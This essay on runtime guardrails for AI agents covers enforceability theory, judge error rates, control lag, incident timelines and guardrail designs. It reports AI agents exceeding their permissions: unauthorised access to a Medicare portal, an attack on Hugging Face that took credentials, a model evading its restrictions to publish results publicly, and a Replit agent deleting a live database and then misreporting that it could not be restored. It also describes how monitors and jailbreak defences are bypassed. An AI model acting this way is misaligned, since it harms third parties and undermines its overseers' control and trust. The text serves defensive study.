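Ray uses the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment to show what a gate can't do when payments are irreversible. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate must allow or block it. Blocking it would disrupt a run in which the confirmation would have arrived, so the gate wouldn't be transparent. If the gate allows the payment and the confirmation never comes, the run has broken the rule and the payment can't be undone, so the gate isn't sound. Waiting for more evidence after the payment doesn't help, because the confirmation could always still arrive.

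A more powerful monitor can enforce this rule. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) analyses monitors that can suppress an action without stopping the program, and can insert actions of their own. Such a monitor, called an edit automaton, would suppress the payment, record it, and send it only once the confirmation arrived.

Ray attributes the difference to irreversibility, saying that a monitor can't delay an irreversible action and send it later. But a payment that a monitor is still holding hasn't happened yet, so there is nothing to reverse. Ray's definition of transparency seems to explain the difference at least as well. It requires the executed actions to match the proposed ones at every step, so any delay counts as interference. A firm that doesn't mind delays could use a gate that holds payments.

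Holding an action until someone confirms it works only if the confirmation can come before the action. A manager can confirm a payment before it goes out, but a supplier sends a receipt only after being paid, so a guardrail that held the payment until the receipt arrived would hold it forever. The agent may also need the payment's result before it can take its next step.

### Events that a guardrail can only observe

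The firm could require a confirmation within 24 hours of each payment. The rule would then be a safety property, because 24 hours without a confirmation would prove a violation. But a gate still couldn't enforce it once the payment had gone out, because the gate can't stop time from passing. Schneider noticed this problem with a rule that limits how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it exceeds the limit.

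Every rule that Schneider's monitors can enforce is a safety property, but there are safety properties they cannot enforce. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) gives an exact condition for enforceability by separating the events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

They illustrate the difference with two rules. The first forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or stop the clock, but it can observe both and refuse logins until enough time has passed. The second rule requires a delivery within three time units of every request. If there has been no delivery by the third tick after a request, the run still obeys the rule, but the fourth tick breaks it, and the monitor can't prevent a tick. In general, a rule is enforceable only if every violation results from an event that the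 monitor can prevent.

The firm can meet this condition by rewriting its confirmation rule to forbid new payments while any earlier payment has gone unconfirmed for more than 24 hours. The gate can enforce this rule because it can check the time and the confirmations, and it can block payments. The rule doesn't require suppliers to confirm anything, but it prevents the agent from paying for weeks without confirmation.

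Control engineers had used the same distinction since the 1980s. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, modelled a supervisor that follows a process as it generates events. The supervisor can disable some events, but it can't disable others or force any event to occur. A set of permitted sequences is controllable if no event that the supervisor can't disable would take the process outside the set. If the permitted sequences aren't controllable, the designer looks for their largest controllable subset, which often means that the supervisor has to step in earlier.

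Suppose a firm lets its agent spend at most EUR 5,000 a year on a software service that costs EUR 450 a month. Once the agent signs up, the supplier collects the money automatically every month until December. A gate that checked only the monthly charges would find the first eleven within the limit and could not stop the twelfth, which brings the total to EUR 5,400. The gate can stop the spending only at sign-up, so it has to refuse a contract that starts in January but can allow one that starts in February and costs EUR 4,950. To do this, it needs the terms of the contract as well as the amount of each charge.

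Which events a guardrail can prevent also depends on where the gate sits. It can at best observe transfers that bypass the gate, so it cannot enforce the daily cap on them, even though the counter works perfectly. Moving the check to the bank's own interface could make the cap enforceable again.

### How small error rates add up

A judge that misses one violation in ten may be good enough for a single email, but an agent may take hundreds of steps. Let q be the probability that any one step is a violation, β the judge's miss rate, and H the number of steps. The chance that a given step is a violation that the judge misses is qβ. If the steps are independent, the chance that none of them is a missed violation is (1 − qβ)^H. The chance of at least one is therefore

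1 − (1 − qβ)^H.

With q = 0.01, β = 0.1 and H = 200, qβ is 0.001. Since 0.999^200 is about 0.82, roughly 18 per cent of runs contain at least one violation that the judge missed. The table gives this probability for other values of β and H, with q fixed at 0.01.

| Steps | No judge | Judge misses 10% | Judge misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

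The judge helps a great deal, but a firm that lengthens its agents' tasks from 20 steps to 200 needs a judge about ten times better to keep the same risk per run. With a lower threshold, the judge would miss less but block more permitted actions. At a false-block rate of 5 per cent, a run of 200 steps would have about ten unnecessary stops. Ray's second theorem shows that, for any given miss rate and information, there is a minimum false-block rate that combining judges with the same information cannot lower. Better information, such as a record of which file a passage came from, can lower this limit.

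A second judge may help less than its miss rate suggests. If two judges each miss 10 per cent of violations and the gate blocks an email whenever either judge flags it, their combined miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 10 per cent. It is 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but two similar language models may well miss the same violations.

The formula assumes that each step is either a violation or not, with the same probability q of a violation each time. It also assumes that the judge applies the same test at every step, that its errors on different steps are independent, and that blocking an action doesn't change what the agent proposes later.

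The steps are probably not independent. An agent that has misread the approved list may email the wrong person ten times, and a judge that missed the first email will probably miss the rest. If the average chance of a missed violation stays at 0.001 per step, such clustering means fewer runs go wrong, but those that do contain more violations. Whatever the pattern, at that average the chance of at least one missed violation in 200 steps can't exceed 200 × 0.001, or 20 per cent, which is only slightly above the formula's 18 per cent.

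The assumption about later proposals is more serious. If the agent responds to a refusal by rewording the email, the judge gets another chance to miss the violation. If the judge misses 10 per cent of violations and its errors are independent, a violation that the agent tries up to ten times has a 65 per cent chance of getting through. When Ray reran an agent with a gate, some attacks succeeded only when the gate was there, which shows that blocking can change what happens next.

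The measured miss rate may also be too low. Firms measure it on a collection of known violations, but an attacker can look for violations that the judge tends to miss. In Ray's tests, adding a short false claim of administrator approval raised the miss rates of most judges. An attacker may also try at every step, which makes q equal to 1. Even if the miss rate stays at 10 per cent, the attacker then has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 steps.

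Ray offers a guarantee that the chance of an unsafe run stays below δ if the firm sets the judge's threshold so that the miss rate is at most δ/H. The guarantee doesn't need independent steps or an estimate of q, but it holds only if the violations used to set the threshold are representative of those the agent will propose. An attacker can break that assumption.

The guarantee also requires many example violations. For a 5 per cent risk over 200 steps, the miss rate has to be 0.025 per cent, or one violation in 4,000. With fewer than 3,999 example violations, Ray's procedure can't find a threshold that certifies this rate, so it blocks everything. The firm can avoid dividing the risk by the number of steps by setting the threshold on whole runs, but then it needs a representative collection of whole runs. Few firms are likely to have thousands of real violations, so for long tasks it makes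 sense to put the worst harms under exact rules wherever possible and use judges for the rest.

### What remains for records and review

An assistant that sends no emails and pays nobody obeys all three of Ray's rules. A gate can prevent actions, but it can't make the agent do useful work. The firm has to check results, such as whether suppliers were paid on time and customers got answers.

A gate can partly enforce quality. "Never deliver a poor report" is formally a safety property, and a judge could check each report for missing sections or contradictory figures before delivery. But some evidence of quality appears only after delivery. Nobody can tell whether a sales forecast was accurate until the quarter ends, or whether an answer solved a customer's problem until the customer has had time to write again. A reviewer can use this later evidence if the firm has kept a record of what the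 agent did.

Checking fairness usually requires comparing runs. Suppose an assistant grants refunds to 80 of 100 customers who write fluent English, but to only 60 of 100 who don't, although their claims are similar. Each refusal may comply with the refund policy, and the difference isn't visible in any single run. The firm could treat a whole year's decisions as one long run and set the gate to keep the gap from ever exceeding ten percentage points. That rule is technically a safety property, but the gap would fluctuate sharply while there were only a few decisions to compare. Later, the gate might block a justified refusal only because of how earlier claims had turned out.

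A stricter test of fairness is whether the same customer would have received the refund if the request had been in better English. Like Schneider's example of information flow, this test concerns a run that never took place. A reviewer can correct the English in stored requests, run the agent again and compare the decisions. A gate could in principle do the same before each refusal, much as Dip and colleagues' harness sends extra queries to check a count. Such a gate would go beyond the monitors in Schneider's theory, which have no information about alternative runs. The check would also be slow, and a single comparison would prove little because an agent may decide differently on the same request from one day to the next.

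Reviews like this can lead to rules that a gate can enforce. If most of the refused customers left out a receipt because they misunderstood the instructions, the firm could block the assistant from refusing a refund for a missing receipt until it has asked for one.

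## How fast must a control loop be?

A guardrail can enforce a rule only if its correction arrives in time. To prevent lasting harm, the whole control loop has to finish before the harm becomes irreversible:

t_detect + t_decide + t_act < t_harm

t_detect is the time from the start of the fault until a person or program detects it, t_decide is the time it then takes to choose a response, and t_act is the time from that choice until the response takes effect. t_harm is the time from the start of the fault until nobody can undo the damage. The left side of the condition is the control lag.

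Zhang and colleagues define "control lag" more narrowly, as the number of steps between when an anomaly is detected and when a correction reaches the model. They warn that a long lag lets failures cascade, because the model keeps building on a corrupted state. Their definition suits a failed tool call, which the harness can detect almost immediately. But for supervision, it leaves out the time before anyone notices the fault, which can be the longest part of the delay.

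### About 180 actions before the stop

Suppose an agent that pays invoices takes an action every 2 seconds. Its dashboard refreshes once a minute, an employee responds to an alert in 5 minutes, and stopping the agent takes 5 seconds. If a fault starts just after a refresh, the control lag is 60 + 300 + 5 = 365 seconds, and the agent takes about 180 actions in that time. The table shows the effect of various improvements.

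| Change | Control lag | Actions before the stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 365 s | 182 |
| Dashboard refreshes continuously | 305 s | 152 |
| Employee responds in 1 minute | 125 s | 62 |
| Software stops the agent when the alert appears | 65 s | 32 |
| Continuous refresh and automatic stop | 5 s | 2 |

A faster dashboard helps little if a person still takes five minutes to respond. The delay can also be longer than the typical response time, because an agent may go wrong while the employee is at lunch. An hour's absence would add 1,800 actions.

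Whether 182 actions are too many depends on t_harm. If the bank executes each payment immediately and can't recall it, the first wrong payment is lost before the dashboard refreshes. But if the bank collects payments and sends them all at 17:00, the employee can cancel them until then. The employee has enough time to do this if the fault starts at 16:50, but not if it starts at 16:56.

Manheim and Homewood set a similar condition for active oversight, where a person watches and can intervene. The person must be able to act before the problem takes effect and understand what the system is doing. They doubt that anyone can meaningfully oversee a language model's changes to complex software in real time, because even the software's developers often don't understand what a change will do. If an engineer needs an hour to work out whether a change is harmful, t_decide is an hour, however quickly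 the alert arrives.

### Checks before, during and after an action

A gate delays every action it checks, including the ones it permits. A monitor that runs alongside the agent avoids this delay but lets some actions through before it can interrupt. A review afterwards is slower still. The next table applies invented checking times to the same agent, whose 200-step run normally takes 400 seconds. It assumes that each check recognises the violation.

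| Check | Time needed | Actions completed before a correction | Time added to the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each action, by an exact rule | 0.1 s | 0 | 20 s |
| Before each action, by a judge | 1 s | 0 | 200 s |
| Before each action, by a person | 5 min | 0 | 16 h 40 min |
| Alongside, by a judge that can interrupt | 15 s to judge, 5 s to stop | 10 | 0 |
| Afterwards, in a daily review | Up to 24 h | Up to 43,200, if the agent keeps working | 0 |

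A slow gate therefore delays work but doesn't reduce safety, provided the action waits for approval. If a firm lets actions through whenever the gate takes too long, the gate has a deadline again and may miss it. The facts can also change during a long wait. If a manager takes five minutes to approve a payment, someone else may have paid the same invoice by then, so the gate should check again just before it releases the money.

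The slower checks can use more information. A judge working alongside the agent has time to read the whole run, and a reviewer the next day may know whether the supplier complained.

A firm can also combine the first two timings by letting the agent continue with reversible steps while a judge reviews the run in parallel, and holding each irreversible step until the judge has caught up. If 5 of the 200 steps are irreversible and the judge needs 15 seconds, this adds at most 75 seconds to the run. A one-second check before every step would add 200 seconds and give the judge much less time for each review. OpenAI's Codex has an "auto-review" mode that is similarly selective. A second model reviews only the tool calls that need elevated permissions, before they run, and either blocks a risky one or asks the user.

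### When a slower loop is enough

t_harm is longer when a mistake can be undone. If an agent spoils a document that has a version history, somebody can restore the old version next week, so a weekly review may be fast enough. But the chance to undo a mistake can expire. A firm that deletes its backups after 30 days needs to find a corrupted database within that time, so a quarterly review would be too slow. Mistakes also become harder to undo as other work builds on them. A wrong price takes seconds to correct at first, but could take weeks once 500 customers have received quotes.

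People may not try to undo an agent's mistake if they don't know they can. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying out the product. By Lemkin's account, he had told the agent to make no more changes. The agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently.

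No one watching a dashboard could have prevented that deletion, because a delete command takes effect almost at once. But the main failure was that only an instruction in the model's context protected the live database, and no gate enforced that instruction.

A data leak is harder to reverse, because people can't be made to forget what they have read. Srikumar and Nguyen mention a two-hour exposure at Meta, which is much longer than the five-minute response in the example but isn't necessarily a failure of speed. The two hours cover everything from the start of the exposure until somebody caught it, and could reflect a missing check, an alert that nobody read, or an employee who lacked the authority to cut off access. Each would need a different remedy. The irreversible harm might also have happened well before the two hours were up, because it occurred when the first unauthorised person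 read the data.

### Eight weeks without an alert

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that the agent was researching health spending during an internal evaluation, and that it read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI and the Australian government say they have no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

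Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relies largely on the Guardian's reporting, reports that the agent gained access on 18 June. OpenAI found this in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs. It notified the agency responsible on 10 September by emailing a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Staff read the email on 11 September and informed Australia's cyber security authority on 15 September.

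The longest delay was the roughly eight weeks before OpenAI noticed anything. Responding to alerts faster wouldn't have shortened it, because there was apparently no alert. OpenAI must have kept some record of the run, or it couldn't have found the access in August. The problem was coverage, because no check detected the violation while the agent was working. Australia's systems didn't detect it either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why.

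OpenAI chose the next delay, of nearly four weeks. It says it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, and concedes that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A warning during those weeks would have come too late to prevent the access, but the agency could have started looking for the files the agent had left on its server.

### The Hugging Face attack

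In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's own monitoring had raised alerts before the attack began. OpenAI's technical report gives this timeline, in universal time:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff link the activity to the test and advise that the test need not stop |
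| 5 July | After an outage and a second alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first confidential data from Hugging Face |
| 13 July, 00:54 | Agents copy more data in the last recorded theft from Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out |
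| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin to stop the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |

In the June failure, OpenAI's on-call staff had the evidence and the time to act but misjudged the danger. The first alert came two weeks before the agents took anything from Hugging Face, so speed wasn't the problem. People investigated the alert and identified the right test, but the on-call staff advised against stopping it. OpenAI doesn't say that they lacked the power to stop it, but its plan to clarify who may decide to pause or end such activity suggests that authority was also a problem.

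On 5 July, OpenAI removed the agents' credentials, and early the next day it brought a rebuilt service online. The agents' first three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but one succeeded less than 47 hours after the rebuild. A feedback loop has to measure the effect of its corrections, and OpenAI's apparently did not. The agents then had internet access for just over three days before they obtained the first data from Hugging Face. An employee would have had ample time to stop them, but no further alert in those days led anyone to intervene.

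Speed mattered most on 19 July, when OpenAI took 5 hours and 34 minutes to get from the alert to the start of the shutdown. The invented invoice agent could have taken about 10,000 actions in that time. During that delay, the agents in OpenAI's test read 956 secrets, such as credentials, from the company's own cloud storage and created an administrator account. Stopping them also took far longer than the five seconds in the example. OpenAI blocked new launches of the test by 20 July and reported that all work with the model family was shut down by 23 July, but then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

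Much of this rests on OpenAI's own account. The company commissioned METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, to review the incident, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore doesn't cover the decision on 27 June or the response on 19 July.

Hugging Face's own control loop included language models that sorted through its security data and helped to flag the intrusion, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. The attackers had spread through its systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

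During its investigation, Hugging Face wanted language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the guardrails on other companies' commercial models blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Anyone who relies on a model for incident response should test it on realistic attack logs beforehand, because a false block during an attack adds to the control lag.

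### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI had been monitoring its internal coding agents and long-running sessions before the attack. Its monitors check the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts), tool calls and sequence of actions for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage or attempts to get around safeguards. But OpenAI had concentrated these monitors on coding by its staff and paid less attention to research workloads such as the July test, which may also explain why nobody noticed the access to the Medicare portal.

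OpenAI has since extended the monitors to training and evaluation runs for its most advanced models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. Under its published time limits, the system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on software that would end a test if nobody answers.

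If both half-hour limits run out, the response takes an hour, plus the time needed to stop the agents. On 19 July, that would have paused the agents at about 13:03, before they read the 956 secrets at 14:43. However, the alert that day came from a general security tool, and OpenAI describes the limits for its chain-of-thought monitors. An hour would also be much too slow to prevent a database deletion or an irreversible payment. The hour starts only when the activity is noticed, so it wouldn't have included the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed the Medicare access.

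The more valuable change may be the new rule that staff must pause a test unless they can show that the alert is false. On 27 June, they knew that the alert was real but saw no need to stop the test. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but an incident is easier to catch in a replay, when one already knows what happened, and OpenAI doesn't report how many false alarms the same monitoring would have raised.

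OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a different deployment, which the company had already paused because of what it saw. Staff had made limited internal use of a model built to work on its own for very long periods. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions and then published the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. A monitor running alongside the agent might have had time to interrupt it during that hour. OpenAI quickly closed the public contest entry, but other researchers had already read it, and six later record-setting submissions to the contest cite it.

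OpenAI paused the model after incidents like this one. It created new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. If the monitor detects an attempt to get around a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. OpenAI then restored limited access. On 20 July 2026, several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention since the restart.

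To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. The company doesn't give a detection rate or say how long the monitor takes to pause a session, so outsiders can't compare its control lag with the time to harm. One of the misses seems more serious than OpenAI judged. When its commands kept hanging, the model issued one that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out before running. If it had run, a monitor that had to read the session first would probably have acted too late, so a command like that needs a gate.

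## How are runtime guardrails built, and how well do they work?

Engineers could build a gate against that process-ending command in several ways. They could run the agent under an account that owns no other processes, so the command could end only the agent's own. A deterministic rule could refuse any command that ends more than one process. A classifier trained on labelled examples could score the command for danger. Or a general language model could act as a judge, reading the command alongside the user's request and deciding whether the user wanted it. Many products combine several of these mechanisms.

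### Permissions and sandboxes

Permissions and sandboxes are in place before the agent starts. An administrator lists the tools, folders and network addresses the agent may use, and the harness or the operating system blocks everything else.

Coding agents often use permission patterns, which match the text of a command or the path of a file. Few of the security rules people write for these agents fit such a pattern. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security instructions in CLAUDE.md files, where developers tell Anthropic's Claude Code how to behave. An automatic classifier estimated that 16.6 per cent of these instructions matched one of the product's built-in controls. But two people labelled a sample of 180 items, and their labels supported only 35 per cent of the classifier's matches, which suggests a true share of about 6 per cent or less. The classifier tended to count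 an instruction as a match if it named a command or file that a pattern could block, even when the pattern couldn't express the whole condition. A permission pattern can't enforce "Never commit secrets", for example, because it doesn't inspect what a file contains.

Sandboxes also need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that each new capability needs configuring and any task requiring network access breaks the isolation. Users respond by loosening the limits. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Most of these rules were very broad. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything.

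### A rule in AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing deterministic rules. Each rule has a trigger, a list of predicates (conditions that are either true or false) and an enforcement. A rule for large payments could look like this:

```
rule @large_payment
trigger PayInvoice
check amount_over_5000
      !has_approval
enforce user_inspection
end
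```

When the model proposes a call to the payment tool, the trigger activates the rule before the harness executes the call. The first predicate is true because the amount is 7,200. The second is also true, because the exclamation mark means "not" and nobody has approved the invoice. Since both are true, the guardrail pauses the agent and prompts the user to confirm the payment. For an invoice of EUR 4,000, the first predicate would be false and the payment would go out without confirmation.

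Most of the work is in writing a program for each predicate. Comparing an amount with 5,000 is trivial, but to catch a split invoice, the predicate would also have to add up earlier payments. Checking for approval requires a register that the agent can't edit. One of Wang and colleagues' examples is a predicate that checks whether a message contains sensitive information. If a language model evaluates that predicate, the rule looks exact but has the model's error rate.

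AgentSpec has four enforcements. It can ask the user, stop the action, carry out a different action, or have the language model re-examine its plan. Guardrails in general choose among these responses:

| Response | What happens to the unapproved payment | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The harness sends it to the bank | If the check was wrong, the money is gone |
| Block | The harness refuses the call and tells the model why | The model may look for another route |
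| Rewrite | The guardrail substitutes another call, such as saving a draft | The model may carry on as if it had paid |
| Ask a person | The call waits for an answer | Delay, and the person may approve carelessly |
| Halt | The run ends | Harmless work stops too |

Wang and colleagues tested their rules in three settings. On RedCode-Exec, a dataset of risky programming tasks covering 25 types of vulnerability, the rules stopped over 90 per cent of unsafe executions. They also prevented all hazardous actions in ten categories of robot tasks and all traffic violations in a set of driving scenarios. The checks added only milliseconds of running time. The developers ran these tests themselves on known types of danger, so the results mainly show that the rules work against dangers somebody has already anticipated.

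Language models were less reliable at thinking of the rules. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules for the robot tasks, 95.56 per cent of the actions they flagged were hazardous, but they caught only 70.96 per cent of the hazards. In driving, o1's rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. o1 dates from 2024, so a current model would probably do better.

### When blocking helps the agent succeed

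Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that a gate that refuses actions increased the number of tasks an agent completed in a simulated airline's customer service. The airline's tools carried out any well-formed request, even one that its policy prohibited. If the agent cancelled a booking that the customer had no right to cancel, the tool reported no error. In 78 per cent of the failures they observed, the database was wrong at the end although no tool had reported a problem.

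Each of the four added gates is a short program that reads the proposed call and the database. The gates block ineligible cancellations, wrong baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to any record the agent hasn't read. When a gate blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, succeeded in 29.6 per cent of 250 runs without the gates and 42.0 per cent with them. A repeat with 750 runs in each condition gave 30.8 and 43.1 per cent. The agent was also more consistent with the gates, solving 26 per cent of the tasks in all five attempts, compared with 8 per cent without them.

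Almost all of the gain came from the cancellation gate. Reddy and colleagues checked the gates by comparing each refused call with the correct solution to the task. All 161 of the cancellation gate's refusals were right, but 40 of the baggage gate's 42 were wrong. Removing the baggage gate from a larger set of five gates slightly raised the success rate. Both gates are deterministic, so a gate with a faulty rule makes the same mistake every time.

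The gates' benefit also depends on the tools not checking policy themselves. In a retail test where the tools already refused prohibited requests, success fell from 62.5 per cent without gates to 57.8 per cent with them. That difference could be chance, though a bug in a gate explains most of it. With GPT-5.2 on the airline tasks, gates were associated with a rise in success from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but Reddy and colleagues haven't repeated that test and call the result suggestive. They also used the same tasks to write and test the gates, and some of the improvement may come from the explanations given with refusals. In one task, the same gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five attempts.

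If a gate's own program crashes, the harness lets the call through. That avoids needless refusals in an experiment, but for irreversible payments it makes more sense for a firm to hold the call until the gate works again.

### A shield that tries each call on a copy

A gate can also predict what a call will do. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gate, called a shield. The shield keeps a model of the agent's surroundings, applies each proposed call to a copy of that model, and allows the real call only if the result obeys rules about places, timing and the content of text.

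The main example is an agent that arranges medical evacuations. Patient records may go only to approved facilities, and only with authorisation for that patient. An agent could break this rule in stages by opening a data feed to an outside network and later placing a record where the feed will carry it. The shield keeps a history of the agent's actions, so it can refuse the step that would first put the record within reach of the outside network.

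Kekatos and colleagues tested the shield with Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, running 12 episodes in each of four conditions. In two conditions, they planted an instruction meant to mislead the agent.

| | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Calls refused per shielded episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2.4 |
| No planted instruction | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4.6 |

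The shield refused nearly twice as many calls in the episodes without an attack, although few of those episodes would have ended in a violation. Kekatos and colleagues warn against treating these refusals as false alarms about whole episodes, because the agent can plan around them, but they accept that the refusals are a real drawback. The count also doesn't separate mistaken refusals from sensible ones, and a model this small may well propose many improper calls even without an attack. The figures are rough because there were only 12 episodes per condition.

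A larger test replaced the language model with a simple program that always chose the fastest evacuation and didn't know the rules about records. Over 400 episodes, the shield reduced violations from 77 per cent to zero, while successful deliveries of the record fell from 100 to 85 per cent. In all 60 failed deliveries, the program could reach no approved facility, so failing was the right outcome. Refusals added a median of two tool calls. Each check took about five microseconds, a negligible time compared with how long a language model takes to propose the call.

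For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues built an AgentSpec-style check that evaluated each call separately. It missed six of nine attacks and blocked calls in three of nine harmless sequences. They had designed the attacks around violations that develop over several steps, so the results are weak evidence of how AgentSpec performs in general.

They also looked for ways to bypass their own shield. Three tools could put a record in a prohibited place without going through the relevant check, and the agent could issue itself the authorisation that a rule required. They fixed both problems and added a test that tries every record-placing tool on a prohibited destination. When they randomly varied the test cases, they found that the shield had been refusing all 33 legitimate requests of one kind, a bug the hand-written tests had missed.

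### The two-stage classifier

When a rule depends on meaning, developers can train a classifier on examples. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, are based on a written "constitution" of what is allowed and what isn't. A language model uses it to generate examples, and developers train the classifiers on those. The classifiers check conversations rather than tool calls, but they too are costly to run because they have to check everything.

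Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the first version of the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent. The later fall to about 1 per cent that Srikumar and Nguyen cite comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a two-stage system.

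A linear probe checks every exchange while Claude writes its answer. It calculates a danger score as a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already computes to write the answer, so the probe adds very little computation. In the paper's worked example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a piece of text about the length of a short word), whereas a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

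If the probe's score stays below a threshold, the answer continues. If not, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the purpose evaluates the prompt and answer together. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 55 per cent and the second classifier at 45 per cent, and refuses if the result is too high. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 550 of every 10,000 exchanges to the second classifier, and the system flagged five. A false alarm by the probe uses some extra computation, but the user notices it only if the combined score is also too high.

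Cunningham and colleagues report how much computation each design needs as a percentage of what the earlier system used. Reading prompts and answers together raised it to 150 per cent, because this needed a larger classifier. Putting a smaller language model in front, along with other efficiency improvements, lowered it to 27.8 per cent, and using the probe lowered it to 3.5 per cent. Applied to the earlier system's overhead of 23.7 per cent, that gives about 0.8 per cent, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure of roughly 1 per cent, calculated for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

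The improvement in false refusals is less clear. Anthropic compares the new rate of 0.05 per cent with 0.38 per cent for the first version. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the earlier design for comparison, it refused only 0.073 per cent of real traffic. Most of the fall must therefore have come from something other than the two-stage check, such as the choice of thresholds.

Attackers could get past the earlier design by disguising content so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful by itself, so the new system checks them together. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the new system over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the earlier design. At the earlier rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12 per cent of the time if the discoveries were independent.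 The new system is probably stronger, but this count alone doesn't establish it.

### Auto mode's judge

Claude Code's auto mode applies a similar two-stage check to tool calls. Anthropic calls the component a classifier, but in the original version it was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model, following written criteria, so it worked as a language-model judge. A proposed call goes through these steps:

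1. Tools that can't change anything, such as searching files, run immediately. So do commands that the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, because dangerous commands could otherwise skip the judge.
2. Edits inside the project folder also run immediately, since version control lets the user review them.
3. The judge checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It first answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt.
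4. If the first answer is to block, the judge considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and turns to the user. If it is running without a user, the process ends.

The judge reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so the agent can't persuade the judge to approve an action, and removes tool results because they might contain planted instructions. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious ones. When Anthropic let the judge read the explanations and tool results, it performed worse. When the judge read only the tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly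 requested. Because the judge doesn't see tool results, it sometimes can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a search result or made it up.

Anthropic published these error rates:

| | Harmless calls blocked, from 10,000 real calls | Overeager actions missed, of 52 real ones | Data thefts missed, of 1,000 synthetic ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

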